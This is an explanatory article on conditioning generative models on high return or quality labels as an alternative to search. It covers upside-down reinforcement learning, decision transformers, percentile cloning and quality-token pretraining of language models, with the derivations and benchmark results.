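# Conditioning Generative Models on High Return as an Alternative to Search

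## Returns, generative models and search

Conditioning a generative model on high return is a way to get good behaviour, or good text, from a model trained only by imitation. Developers collect records of past attempts at a task, label each one with how well it turned out, and train the model to reproduce the attempts given their labels. When they use the model, they supply a high label, and the model generates the kind of output that had such labels in the data. The method is a candidate replacement for search because it does not involve generating alternatives, scoring them and choosing the best.

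In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version of this idea, called upside-down reinforcement learning, for machines that learn by trial and error. The idea has since spread beyond that setting. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, find it in language models fine-tuned on the best of their own answers, in robots that practise a task and then train on their successful runs, and in decision transformers, which are sequence models that take a desired return as an input.

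### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. At each step, the system has a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and takes an action. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually gives probabilities, with π(a | s) denoting the probability of taking action a in state s. After each action, the environment provides a number, called the reward, and a new state, until the episode ends.

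Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the sum of all the rewards in an episode. A trajectory is the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards in order. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end. If a three-step episode earns rewards of 2, 0 and 3, its return is 5, and its return-to-go is 5 at the first step and 3 at the second. Many texts also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this factor can be set to 1 when the length of the task is known in advance, which leaves the plain sum.

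Writing can be described in the same scheme. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far as the state and the next token as the action. The environment only appends the token, and a reward may arrive only at the end, for instance 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) uses both this token-by-token description and a coarser one, in which the prompt is the state and the entire response is a single action. The coarser description makes writing a one-step problem, called a contextual bandit after the slot machine. A player sees some context, pulls one arm and collects one payout, and the choice has no effect on the next round.

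### Learning from a fixed dataset

Most reinforcement learning methods collect their own data by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets only a fixed set of trajectories. The policy that produced them, called the behaviour policy, might be a human operator, an old controller, or a mixture of many policies of uneven skill, and the learner often knows it only through the data. Murphy gives two reasons why offline learning is harder. First, the data do not show what would have followed from an action that nobody took in a given state, and the learner cannot try the action to find out. Second, the finished policy may meet states that are missing from the data. Murphy regards generalising to such states as the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

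The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and ignores the rewards. This is sensible when an expert produced the data. When the data contain both good and bad choices, a perfect clone makes each as often as the behaviour policy did, so it earns the same average return.

A cloned policy is a generative model, meaning a model of a probability distribution from which one can draw new samples. A language model is a generative model of text. Both model conditional distributions, which the whole method relies on. The conditional distribution P(A | B) gives the probabilities of A among only the cases where B holds. For example, White's first moves in chess have certain frequencies across all recorded games and probably slightly different ones among the games that White won. A model could learn either set. An ordinary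 policy conditions only on the state, while a return-conditioned policy also conditions on the return that followed. From here on, "the condition" means this second item, the value or event that the user supplies.

### Search and reward maximisation

Search is one well-established way to do better than the average of the data. It generates or simulates candidates, scores them, and keeps the best. Planning is search over futures, and it needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Murphy describes its simplest form, forward search, which considers every action from the current state, every state that could follow, every action from each of those, and so on to some depth. It then takes the first action on the best path. The work grows exponentially with depth. With three states and two actions, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 60 million paths. Monte Carlo tree search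 reduces the work by simulating a limited number of futures and devoting more of them to actions that have scored well so far. AlphaGo, the first AI system to beat a human grandmaster at Go, used Monte Carlo tree search.

Some cruder search methods don't use a tree. Random shooting samples whole sequences of actions from a proposal policy, evaluates the reward of each, and keeps the best one. With a language model, this means generating several answers, scoring each, and showing the user only the top one. The cross-entropy method refines this by fitting a new proposal distribution to the best few candidates, sampling again from that, and repeating, so it alternates between searching and imitating the best candidates. All of these methods need a scorer when they are used, and they optimize for high scores as strongly as the number of candidates allows. Quantilizers, a related method, optimize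 less strongly by sampling at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

The other established approach puts the effort into training, using methods that Jaeger and Geiger divide into two families. Value learning trains a function, usually written Q(s, a), to predict the return that follows each action, and the policy then picks the action with the highest prediction. Policy gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward, without predicting returns. Both can optimize for goals that ordinary supervised learning cannot. For example, the running time of a piece of code is easy to measure, but there is no formula whose slope could be used to train a network to make the code faster.

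Maximising reward is awkward with a fixed dataset because a policy that takes the action with the highest predicted value tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated, and there are no new trials to correct the mistake. Murphy likens the result to an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for inputs that fool a network. Offline methods therefore add constraints or penalties that keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, or that lower the estimated value of actions poorly covered by the data. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) also observe that supervised learning tends to be stable and to improve steadily with more data and computation, whereas the results of deep reinforcement learning are sensitive to settings and hard to replicate. They see this contrast as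 the reason researchers looked for methods closer to supervised learning.

### Predicting the actions behind good outcomes

Return-conditioned learning keeps the machinery of behaviour cloning and adds one input. For every step of every trajectory, the model receives the state and the return of that trajectory and has to predict the action. Write g(τ) for the return of trajectory τ. Training then minimises the sum, over all steps t of all trajectories in the data, of

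−log π(a_t | s_t, g(τ)).

This is the usual loss for a prediction task, and it is small when the model gives high probability to the action the behaviour policy took. Poor trajectories stay in the training set, labelled with their low returns, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that a suitably structured model can use them to inform its predictions at high returns.

When the model is used, the attempt has not yet produced a return, so the user has to supply one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues represent this with a conditioning function f(s), which gives the return to request in each state. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the return stored in the dataset, which a finished attempt achieved, and the return requested by the user, which is a target for a new attempt. The two are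 easy to confuse because both enter the model through the same input.

Russo summarises the principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". The method does not estimate value functions or compute policy gradients. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the data exactly, training recovers their true conditional distribution of actions, P(a | s, g). This distribution can be written in terms of the behaviour policy using Bayes' rule.

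The derivation is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(a | s, g) = P(a and g | s) / P(g | s).

The numerator is the probability that, in state s, the behaviour policy takes action a and return g follows. It splits into the probability of the action and the probability of the return given the action:

P(a and g | s) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a).

Because the data came from the behaviour policy, written β, the term P(a | s) is simply β(a | s). Substituting gives the central formula:

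**P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).**

The return-conditioned policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor. The factor is above 1 when return g follows action a more often than it follows the behaviour policy's actions on average, and below 1 when it follows a less often. An action that g never follows gets probability zero. An action that the behaviour policy never takes has β(a | s) = 0, so exact conditioning also gives it probability zero, whatever return the user requests and however good the action might have been.

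In the formula, P(g | s, a) is the probability of getting return g after action a in state s when the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. It therefore depends on the quality of the action, the skill of the later choices and luck in the environment. It is the probability of one particular return, whereas value learning uses the average return. The denominator P(g | s) is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to one. It measures coverage, which is how probable the requested return is in the training data from state s. Where coverage is zero, the formula divides by zero and defines no policy.

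Besides a numerical return, the condition can be any event recorded in the data, such as "the answer was correct" or "a reviewer rated this text as high quality". For yes-or-no success, Russo, Brun and Sun, and Sarangi and Sinha all use Bayes' rule in the same way to derive the conditioned policy's probability for an action. It equals the behaviour policy's probability for that action, times the chance of success after the action, divided by the overall chance of success from that state. Sarangi and Sinha also derive a policy conditioned on failure, in which the chances of failure replace the chances of success.

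### A running example

Suppose a system makes one decision per episode, always in the same situation, and a log records each action and its return. Three actions appear in the log.

| Action | Share of the log | Return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | always 6 | 6 |
| Gamble | 30% | 10 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Skilled | 10% | always 8 | 8 |

The behaviour policy's average return is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.0. Behaviour cloning would reproduce the 60/30/10 split and have the same average return. The skilled action has the highest average return, 8, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time.

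Now condition on a return of exactly 8. Steady never returns 8 and neither does Gamble, so P(8 | Steady) and P(8 | Gamble) are both zero, while P(8 | Skilled) is 1. The coverage of the condition is

P(8) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

and the formula gives

- P(Steady | 8) = 0.6 × 0 / 0.1 = 0
- P(Gamble | 8) = 0.3 × 0 / 0.1 = 0
- P(Skilled | 8) = 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1.

Conditioning raises the probability of Skilled from 10% to 100%, so the conditioned policy always picks it and gets an average return of 8. In a log of 1,000 decisions with exactly these proportions, 100 have a return of 8, and all 100 are Skilled.

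Value learning would make the same choice by averaging the returns of each action, which gives 6, 2 and 8, and taking the action with the largest average. Search could also find Skilled if it had a way to score actions before committing to one, but it would sometimes miss it, because ten candidates drawn from the behaviour policy include Skilled with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Conditioning needs neither the averages nor a scorer, but someone has to choose the target return of 8, which the formula does not supply. That target happens to work well here. Only Skilled ever returns 8, so the choice of action is certain, and Skilled never returns anything else, so the policy earns exactly what the user requested.

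## Training an agent to act on a requested return

Most tasks take many steps, with rewards arriving along the way. Once an agent has earned part of the return that the user asked for, it only needs to earn the rest, so the condition has to change during the episode. Developers therefore label each recorded step with its return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. When the trained network acts, a program lowers the target by the amount of each reward the agent receives.

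### Commands in upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed reversing value learning, so that the network takes the desired return as an input and outputs an action. The network also takes a horizon, the number of steps in which to earn that return. The two numbers make up a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time".

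The training examples are made in hindsight. Whatever the agent was trying to do, its actions are an example of how to earn the reward they earned in the time they took. In the three-step episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3, the first action is an example of how to earn 2 in one step, 2 in two steps and 5 in three steps. The second is an example of how to earn 0 in one step and 3 in two, and the last is an example of how to earn 3 in one. An episode of T steps gives T(T + 1)/2 examples, so 1,000 steps give about half a million. Schmidhuber also describes a looser command, to earn more than a stated amount. Its training examples are the same actions, labelled with half, three-quarters or seven-eighths of what they earned.

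Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. When states, returns and horizons are few enough to count, no network is necessary. The probability of action a, given state s, desired return d and horizon h, is

N(a, s, d, h) / N(s, d, h).

The denominator counts the recorded segments that start in s, last h steps and earn d. The numerator counts how many of these begin with action a. Their ratio is the conditional distribution from Bayes' rule, estimated from frequencies.

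A toy environment shows why the horizon matters. From the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A second action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a state where the only action gives a reward of −1. An agent asked for a return of 1 should take the first action if the horizon is one step and the second if it is two. In realistic tasks, most combinations of state, return and horizon never occur in the data, so a network has to generalise from similar combinations that do.

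After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the desired return and reduces the horizon by one. The labels in a recorded trajectory change in the same way, so the network receives inputs like those it was trained on. Subtracting a negative reward raises the desired return, possibly beyond anything achievable, so Srivastava and colleagues cap it at an estimate of the maximum return.

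Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with 20 runs each, letting the agent collect its own data in rounds. It solved LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, but learned more slowly than one of the two standard methods. It clearly beat both on a task in the video game Doom, matched the best of three standard methods on a swimming robot, and learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than the others. The researchers then delayed all rewards until the last step. The standard methods became unstable, learned very slowly or failed completely, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance. The delay doesn't change an episode's total return, so the label on its first action stays the same.

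One trained LunarLander agent also followed requests for lower returns, with a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained returns. The command has to affect the network's output, because otherwise the network only clones the behaviour in its training data. Attaching the command to the state as extra inputs gave very inconsistent results, and the method became reliable only with networks in which the command multiplies other signals.

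### Conditioning on returns or on advantages

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached almost the same method from a different starting point. They looked for the distribution of trajectories with the highest expected return among all distributions that stay close to the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory τ with return g by an exponential factor:

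P*(τ, g) ∝ P(τ, g) × exp(g/λ),

where P describes the data and a smaller λ allows a larger departure from them. This splits into two parts:

P*(τ | g) = P(τ | g) and P*(g) ∝ P(g) × exp(g/λ).

The left-hand equation keeps the behaviour at each return the same as in the data, and supervised learning can fit it directly. All of the improvement comes from the right-hand equation, which favours high target returns but also accounts for how often they occur in the data.

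Kumar and colleagues also tried a different label, the advantage, which is the return-to-go minus the return expected from that state. An ordinary return reflects the quality of both the action and the situation, so a good move from a losing position has a low return, but it can have a high advantage. Computing advantages requires a value function, which makes this version more complicated.

The advantage version did substantially better on all four benchmark tasks. They also ran both versions on fixed datasets of one million steps from a half-trained policy. Conditioning on advantage beat the average return in the data, but conditioning on return did only about as well as behaviour cloning. In 2019 it was therefore unclear whether return conditioning alone could work offline.

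### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Decision Transformer* that an agent could be trained to act on a requested return. They treated trajectories as a kind of text and trained a small version of GPT on them. GPT is a transformer, a network in which each position in a sequence can use information from other positions, and learned weights determine how much each one contributes. In GPT, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

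The sequence contains three tokens per step, in this order:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R is the return-to-go, s is the state and a is the action. The return-to-go replaces past rewards because past rewards would not specify what the user wants in the future. It comes before the action so that the model can use it when choosing the action.

The model takes the last K steps as input, or 3K tokens. K was 30 for most Atari games, 50 for Pong, and 20 for the simulated walking robots. A separate learned layer turns each type of token into a vector, and images use a convolutional network. The model then adds a vector for the time step to each token's vector, using the same one for all three tokens in a step.

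Chen and colleagues train on stretches of K steps sampled from the dataset. At each state token, the model predicts the action that followed. The loss is the usual −log probability for discrete actions, and the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, averaged over the steps, for continuous ones. Squared error teaches the model the average action rather than the whole distribution. If half of the successful drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average action would be to drive into it. Training the model to predict states and returns as well as actions did not improve performance.

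To use the model, a program runs the following loop:

1. Set the first return token to the target and observe the first state.
2. Give the model the last K steps and take the action it outputs.
3. Observe the reward and the new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the return token and add the result to the sequence, along with the new state.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the episode ends.

If the target return is 3,600 and the first reward is 3, the next return token is 3,597. For the walking robots, Chen and colleagues based the target mostly on expert performance. For Atari, they set it to either about the highest return in the data or about five times that. In Seaquest, the model scored higher than the best episode in its data.

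### The 2021 results

The Atari experiments used 500,000 steps per game, which is 1% of a large record of another agent's training. The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-learning method that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. Scores in the table are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100.

| Game | Decision transformer | Decision transformer, K = 1 | Cloning the top 10% | Cloning all data | CQL |
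|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Chen and colleagues called the method competitive with CQL in three of the four games. This is fair, but the evidence is weak. They used three training runs per game, and the reported spread of the Breakout score, 97.5, is larger than the method's lead over CQL. In Seaquest, all the methods score close to random play.

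When the context was removed by setting K = 1, the model received only the current return-to-go and state, and its score fell by more than 70% in Breakout and almost to zero in Pong. This is surprising because each state already included several recent frames, which would normally be enough to choose an action. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

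The walking tasks come from D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for offline learning. "Medium" datasets come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, "medium-replay" datasets contain everything recorded while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" datasets combine equal amounts of medium and expert data. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 across nine datasets for three robots, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

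Key-to-Door tests whether a method can connect an action with a much later reward. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in the last room only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random walks, the decision transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and CQL in 13.3%. CQL updates each value estimate from the estimate one step later, so the reward affects early estimates only after its effect has passed back through the whole episode. The decision transformer has the outcome in its input from the first step. But cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1%, so the advantage seems to come from labelling with hindsight and not from the transformer.

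Results with delayed rewards on D4RL were similar. When Chen and colleagues moved all rewards to the last step for Hopper, a one-legged robot, CQL's score on the medium-expert data fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3.

### Percentile cloning as a baseline

If the user only ever wants high returns, a shortcut is to clone the best trajectories. Chen and colleagues tested this as percentile cloning. They ranked the data by episode return, kept the top X%, and trained a model on those episodes without a return input. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, treats filtering and conditioning as members of one family. With unlimited data, cloning the top tenth of trajectories amounts to conditioning on a return in the top tenth.

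On eight medium and medium-replay datasets, the published averages are 56.1 for the decision transformer and 56.7 for cloning the top 10% of the data, though the eight decision transformer scores in the table average 54.9. Cloning averaged 52.7 with the top 25% of the data, 49.4 with the top 40% and 39.5 with all of it. So on these tasks, using a transformer with return labels scored no higher on average than discarding 90% of the data and cloning the rest.

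The Atari results show the opposite. In Breakout, cloning the top 10% of the data scored 28.5, compared with 267.5 for the decision transformer, and the score rose to 73.5, 108.2 and 138.9 as the share of data grew to 25%, 40% and 100%. The top 10% of 500,000 steps is only about 50,000, and from these the network has to learn to find the ball and see how the paddle moves, as well as how to play. Bad games are just as useful as good ones for learning to see the ball and paddle, but filtering discards them. Labelling the games by return keeps this information and lets the network learn which choices belong to which level of play.

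Scarce data may not be the whole explanation. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained on 4.1 billion steps from 41 Atari games, so even the top 10% of trajectories from each game made up a very large dataset. Their decision transformer still did better when trained on all the data than on those top trajectories alone, and it beat a model trained to imitate them. They argue that poor play is more varied than good play, and that the network learns the consequences of bad decisions from it.

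Labelling everything also has a drawback, since the network has to represent every level of skill and not only the best one. It also fails on some tasks. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) compares both approaches on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and few of the recorded trajectories succeed on the larger mazes. Cloning the successful trajectories averaged 41.4, while the decision transformer, at its default settings, averaged 19.8. Anyone building a return-conditioned policy should therefore run percentile cloning as a baseline. Its main inconvenience is that finding the best X requires trials in the environment, but finding the best target return usually does too.

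### What the transformer adds

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers, whose only inputs were the current state and the condition. Over twelve D4RL walking datasets, including three of random behaviour, it averaged 54.7, against 57.0 for the decision transformer and 56.2 for cloning the top 10%. On these tasks, the transformer added two or three points at most. Network size and the amount of regularisation (measures against overfitting) mattered more, which may also explain why Kumar and colleagues had found return conditioning so weak offline.

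The results probably differ from those on Atari because the walking tasks give the network the robot's state directly as a short list of numbers, while an Atari agent has to work from images. The Atari results show that history can matter a great deal, but neither experiment shows that a transformer is necessary in general.

The choice of condition made the largest difference. On AntMaze, the two-layer network averaged 25.6 when conditioned on return and 53.5 when conditioned on the location of the goal. A location gives the network much more information about where to go than a return does, but to provide it, the developer has to know that the reward depends on reaching that place.

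Emmons and colleagues also varied the requested return on a medium-expert dataset for a two-legged robot. The returns in this dataset form two clusters, one from the medium policy and one from the expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70 and a target of 110 a return of about 105, with no returns in between, so the network in effect imitated one cluster or the other. Chen and colleagues had reported that returns followed the target almost perfectly for the same type of robot, but they used medium-replay data, which come from a policy at many stages of learning. A return-conditioned policy can apparently produce intermediate returns only if the data contain behaviour at those levels.

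A developer therefore cannot choose the right target from the scale of returns alone. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task, as Chen and colleagues had, and they describe choosing it without trials in the environment as an open problem. Prediction error on held-out data was also an unreliable guide to other settings. In one set of tests, models with nearly identical error earned returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

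### Inferring a target instead of setting one

A hand-set target is especially impractical for a model that plays many games, each with its own scoring. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the model predict the return. They moved the return token after the observation, so that the model learns a distribution over returns given the situation, and then a distribution over actions given the return. Sampling from the first distribution directly would reproduce the mixed quality of the data. They therefore tilt it towards high returns:

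P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(R | history) × exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)).

R_low and R_high are the ends of the return scale, −20 and 100. The constant κ, which they set to 10, controls the strength of the tilt. At each step the program samples a return from this distribution and then an action conditioned on that return, with no change to training. The exponential factor is the one Kumar and colleagues derived for choosing targets, but here the program applies it separately in every situation.

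Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to a return of 20, 45% to a return of 60, just under 5% to a return of 90, and one in 100,000 to a return of 100. After the tilt, these become about 2%, 42%, 57% and 0.03%. The return of 90 is now the most probable, but the return of 100 is still very rare because the model gave it almost no probability to begin with. Lee and colleagues call targets like 90 high but plausible. Plausible returns can still depend on luck, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) noted that nobody had thoroughly tested this family of methods in environments with much randomness.

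Drawing 128 returns from the model and conditioning on the highest worked about as well. This is a small search over predicted returns rather than over actions or futures, so it needs no simulator or separate scorer.

The largest model, with 200 million parameters, reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the 41 games, compared with 101% for its training data. It beat a behaviour clone with the same architecture in 31 of the games, but models trained on a single game were still better. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run at this size. Five runs of a smaller model gave fairly consistent scores, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky run. Performance also rose steadily with model size, whereas CQL's did not.

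Researchers continued to study how to choose the target return. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes the standard method, unlike the multi-game version, as depending on a target set by a human.

### Comparison with value-based methods in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that the decision transformer outscored CQL on D4RL, but they had copied CQL's scores from an earlier paper. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a corrected version of the datasets, it scored higher than the decision transformer, averaging 63.0 against 57.0 over their twelve datasets. On the nine datasets from the original comparison, their results average 80.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the decision transformer.

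A more recent test gives a mixed result. Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a four-legged robot to walk, using four D4RL datasets and four runs per setting. They included CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. In the dense setting, the robot received its usual reward at every step. In the sparse setting, a trajectory counted as 1 if its return was in the top quarter of the dataset and as 0 otherwise. Averaging their scores over the four datasets gives:

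| Rewards | Decision transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
| Sparse | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

The value-based methods score higher than the decision transformer when rewards are dense, but with sparse rewards the decision transformer scores about the same as CQL. The decision transformer's results varied less between runs, though it needed considerably more computation. Its sparse average depends heavily on the medium-expert dataset, where it scored 120.6, against 90.2 with dense rewards. This is possibly because "top quarter" picks out expert trajectories cleanly, while a numerical target may land between the two clusters, as it did for Emmons and colleagues. One robot and four runs are too few to support a general ranking.

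By 2026 the approach was established enough for the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to give the decision transformer its own chapter, as a major alternative to value-based offline learning. But new methods tend to change what the model is conditioned on or to bring back value functions. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) object in *DT-JEPA* that very different futures can have the same return, so the return gives little information about what to do. Their model conditions on its own prediction of the future, represented as a vector, and can learn from trajectories without reward labels. To adapt it to a particular task, they let it collect some new data and train a value function to guide it towards higher reward. They report better results on D4RL than earlier decision transformers and other offline methods.

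## Training a language model on quality and reward labels

A language model can take a label as part of its input, just as the decision transformer takes a desired return. Developers put a label, usually called a control token, in front of each piece of training text to state its score, and the user later supplies the label that good text had. As with returns, exact conditioning multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that grows with its chance of getting the requested label. The label "good" therefore means whatever the scorer rates as good, so the results depend heavily on how developers set up the labelling.

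A program, a small classifier or a second language model can score the training text. A program can count violations of a style guide exactly and with very little compute, but few qualities are so easy to count. A small classifier can score a whole corpus for one quality, such as toxicity. A second language model can apply almost any written criteria, but it needs much more compute per document. The builder also has to choose how much text each label covers. One label per document is simple, but it gives good and bad passages the same label, while sentence-level labels can distinguish them.

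Two quality levels can each have plenty of examples, but adding more levels leaves the top one with better text and less of it, which reduces its coverage. Each level can be marked with a new token, which has no meaning before training, or with ordinary words such as "high", which leave the vocabulary unchanged. A written critique can replace the level and give reasons for the judgement. If the model is trained to predict the label as well as the text, it also learns to recognise poor text, and developers can use this ability to steer generation.

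### Reward quantiles and good or bad tokens

Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark* (2022), fine-tuned GPT-2 to write less toxic text. They had the model continue 85,000 prompts, scored the continuations with a commercial toxicity classifier, and sorted them into five equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile had its own new token, which went before the prompt in training. The model then wrote more continuations under the best token, and these joined the pool for the next round of sorting and training. For a continuation y of prompt x in quantile k, training maximises

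log π(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL(p₀ ‖ π),

where r_k is the quantile's token and p₀ is the original model. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty adds up this difference over all the tokens in the continuation, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

To test the trained model, Lu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each new prompt. The probability that at least one was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The same classifier supplied the training labels and the test scores, but human raters also judged the text less toxic than text from the original model or PPO. Using more quantiles reduced toxicity further but made the text slightly less fluent.

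Quark corrects a model that has already learned to write toxic text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general corpus. They scored every sentence, or every line of code, and put a "good" token before it if the score reached a threshold and a "bad" token otherwise. For a document with n segments, training maximises

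log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ),

where cⁱ is the token before segment xⁱ. The tokens are part of the sequence, so this objective also rewards predicting them correctly. Labelling segments worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three separate aims: less toxic text, less personal information, and Python code that follows the standard style guide. For each aim, they compared ordinary pretraining with five methods:

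- Conditional training uses the good and bad tokens.
- Filtering discards documents with a low average score and repeats the rest to reach the same number of training tokens.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same with the advantage in place of R.

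Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, as measured by the classifier that had supplied the labels. It was also the only method whose trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability was among the best on all three tasks. The researchers estimated general ability from how closely a model's output distribution matched GPT-3's. Filtering, however, produced fewer style violations, and its models solved more programming problems when allowed 100 attempts at each.

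Using labels from earlier in pretraining also lowered the score for personal information, which was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. But none of the methods made unwanted text impossible to elicit, and the models' scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of automated attacks.

### Introspective Training

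These early systems were small and used labels mainly to avoid bad text. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, tests whether quality labels can make much larger models more capable. An open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, acts as the judge. It scores each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. It then gives an overall score on the same scale and a critique of one or two sentences.

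In most of the experiments, the label is the overall score written as low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the label along with the document. During fine-tuning, the label goes in the system message, which does not count towards the loss, so the model uses the label without learning to predict it.

In the main test, Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens. They labelled only documents from one maths collection and one code collection, which made up about 22% of the training tokens, or 15% before they reweighted the mixture. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 with ordinary training to 48.7 with the labels. Most of the gain came from maths and code. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2. General knowledge scores improved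 slightly, and the score on one science benchmark fell by two points.

The ordinary model was trained on the same mixture. At test time, the researchers also tried putting the labels in front of its prompts, in case a word like "high" helped by itself. When they ran the labelled model without a label, it did about as well as the ordinary model, so the gain depends on supplying the label.

Cui and colleagues claim that ordinary training needs up to 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same scores. They count the cost of the judge as well as the cost of training:

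total operations = 6 × N_train × T_train + 2 × N_judge × T_judge,

where N is a model's number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it processes. The judge needs to score each document only once, however many times the model trains on it. The figure of 2.8 comes from further training on maths or code alone. On the general mixture, ordinary training needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as much computation to match the labelled model's coding scores, and it never matched the maths scores within the range tested.

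The evidence is more mixed for models that have already trained on far more data. Cui and colleagues took two checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter model, one after 12 trillion tokens and one after 18 trillion, and trained them further on maths or code. Labels raised the earlier checkpoint's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 55.2 to 65.8. They raised the later checkpoint's score by about ten points, but lowered its score on MBPP, another programming benchmark, by about five. Ordinary maths training lowered the later checkpoint's score on GSM8K from 92.1 to 78.3, while training with labels lowered it only to 87.5.

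Gains in fine-tuning were smaller. On three datasets, the average rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0, and from 43.7 to 45.4. Fine-tuning data are usually heavily selected, so most documents get similar scores and the labels carry little information. Comparing documents with each other can help. For the third dataset, the judge compared each document with seven others, and the researchers used the results to rank the documents and divide them into five levels. This raised the average to 46.1.

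### Omitting the label or setting it low

Cui and colleagues also tested every label on models that had first trained on 95 billion tokens without labels. In the table, the second column shows results for a model that then trained on the general mixture. The maths columns are for a model that then trained only on maths, and the code columns are for one that then trained only on code. MATH consists of competition problems.

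| Label supplied | General mixture, average of eight | Maths: GSM8K | Maths: MATH | Code: HumanEval | Code: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.8 | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| None | 46.8 | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
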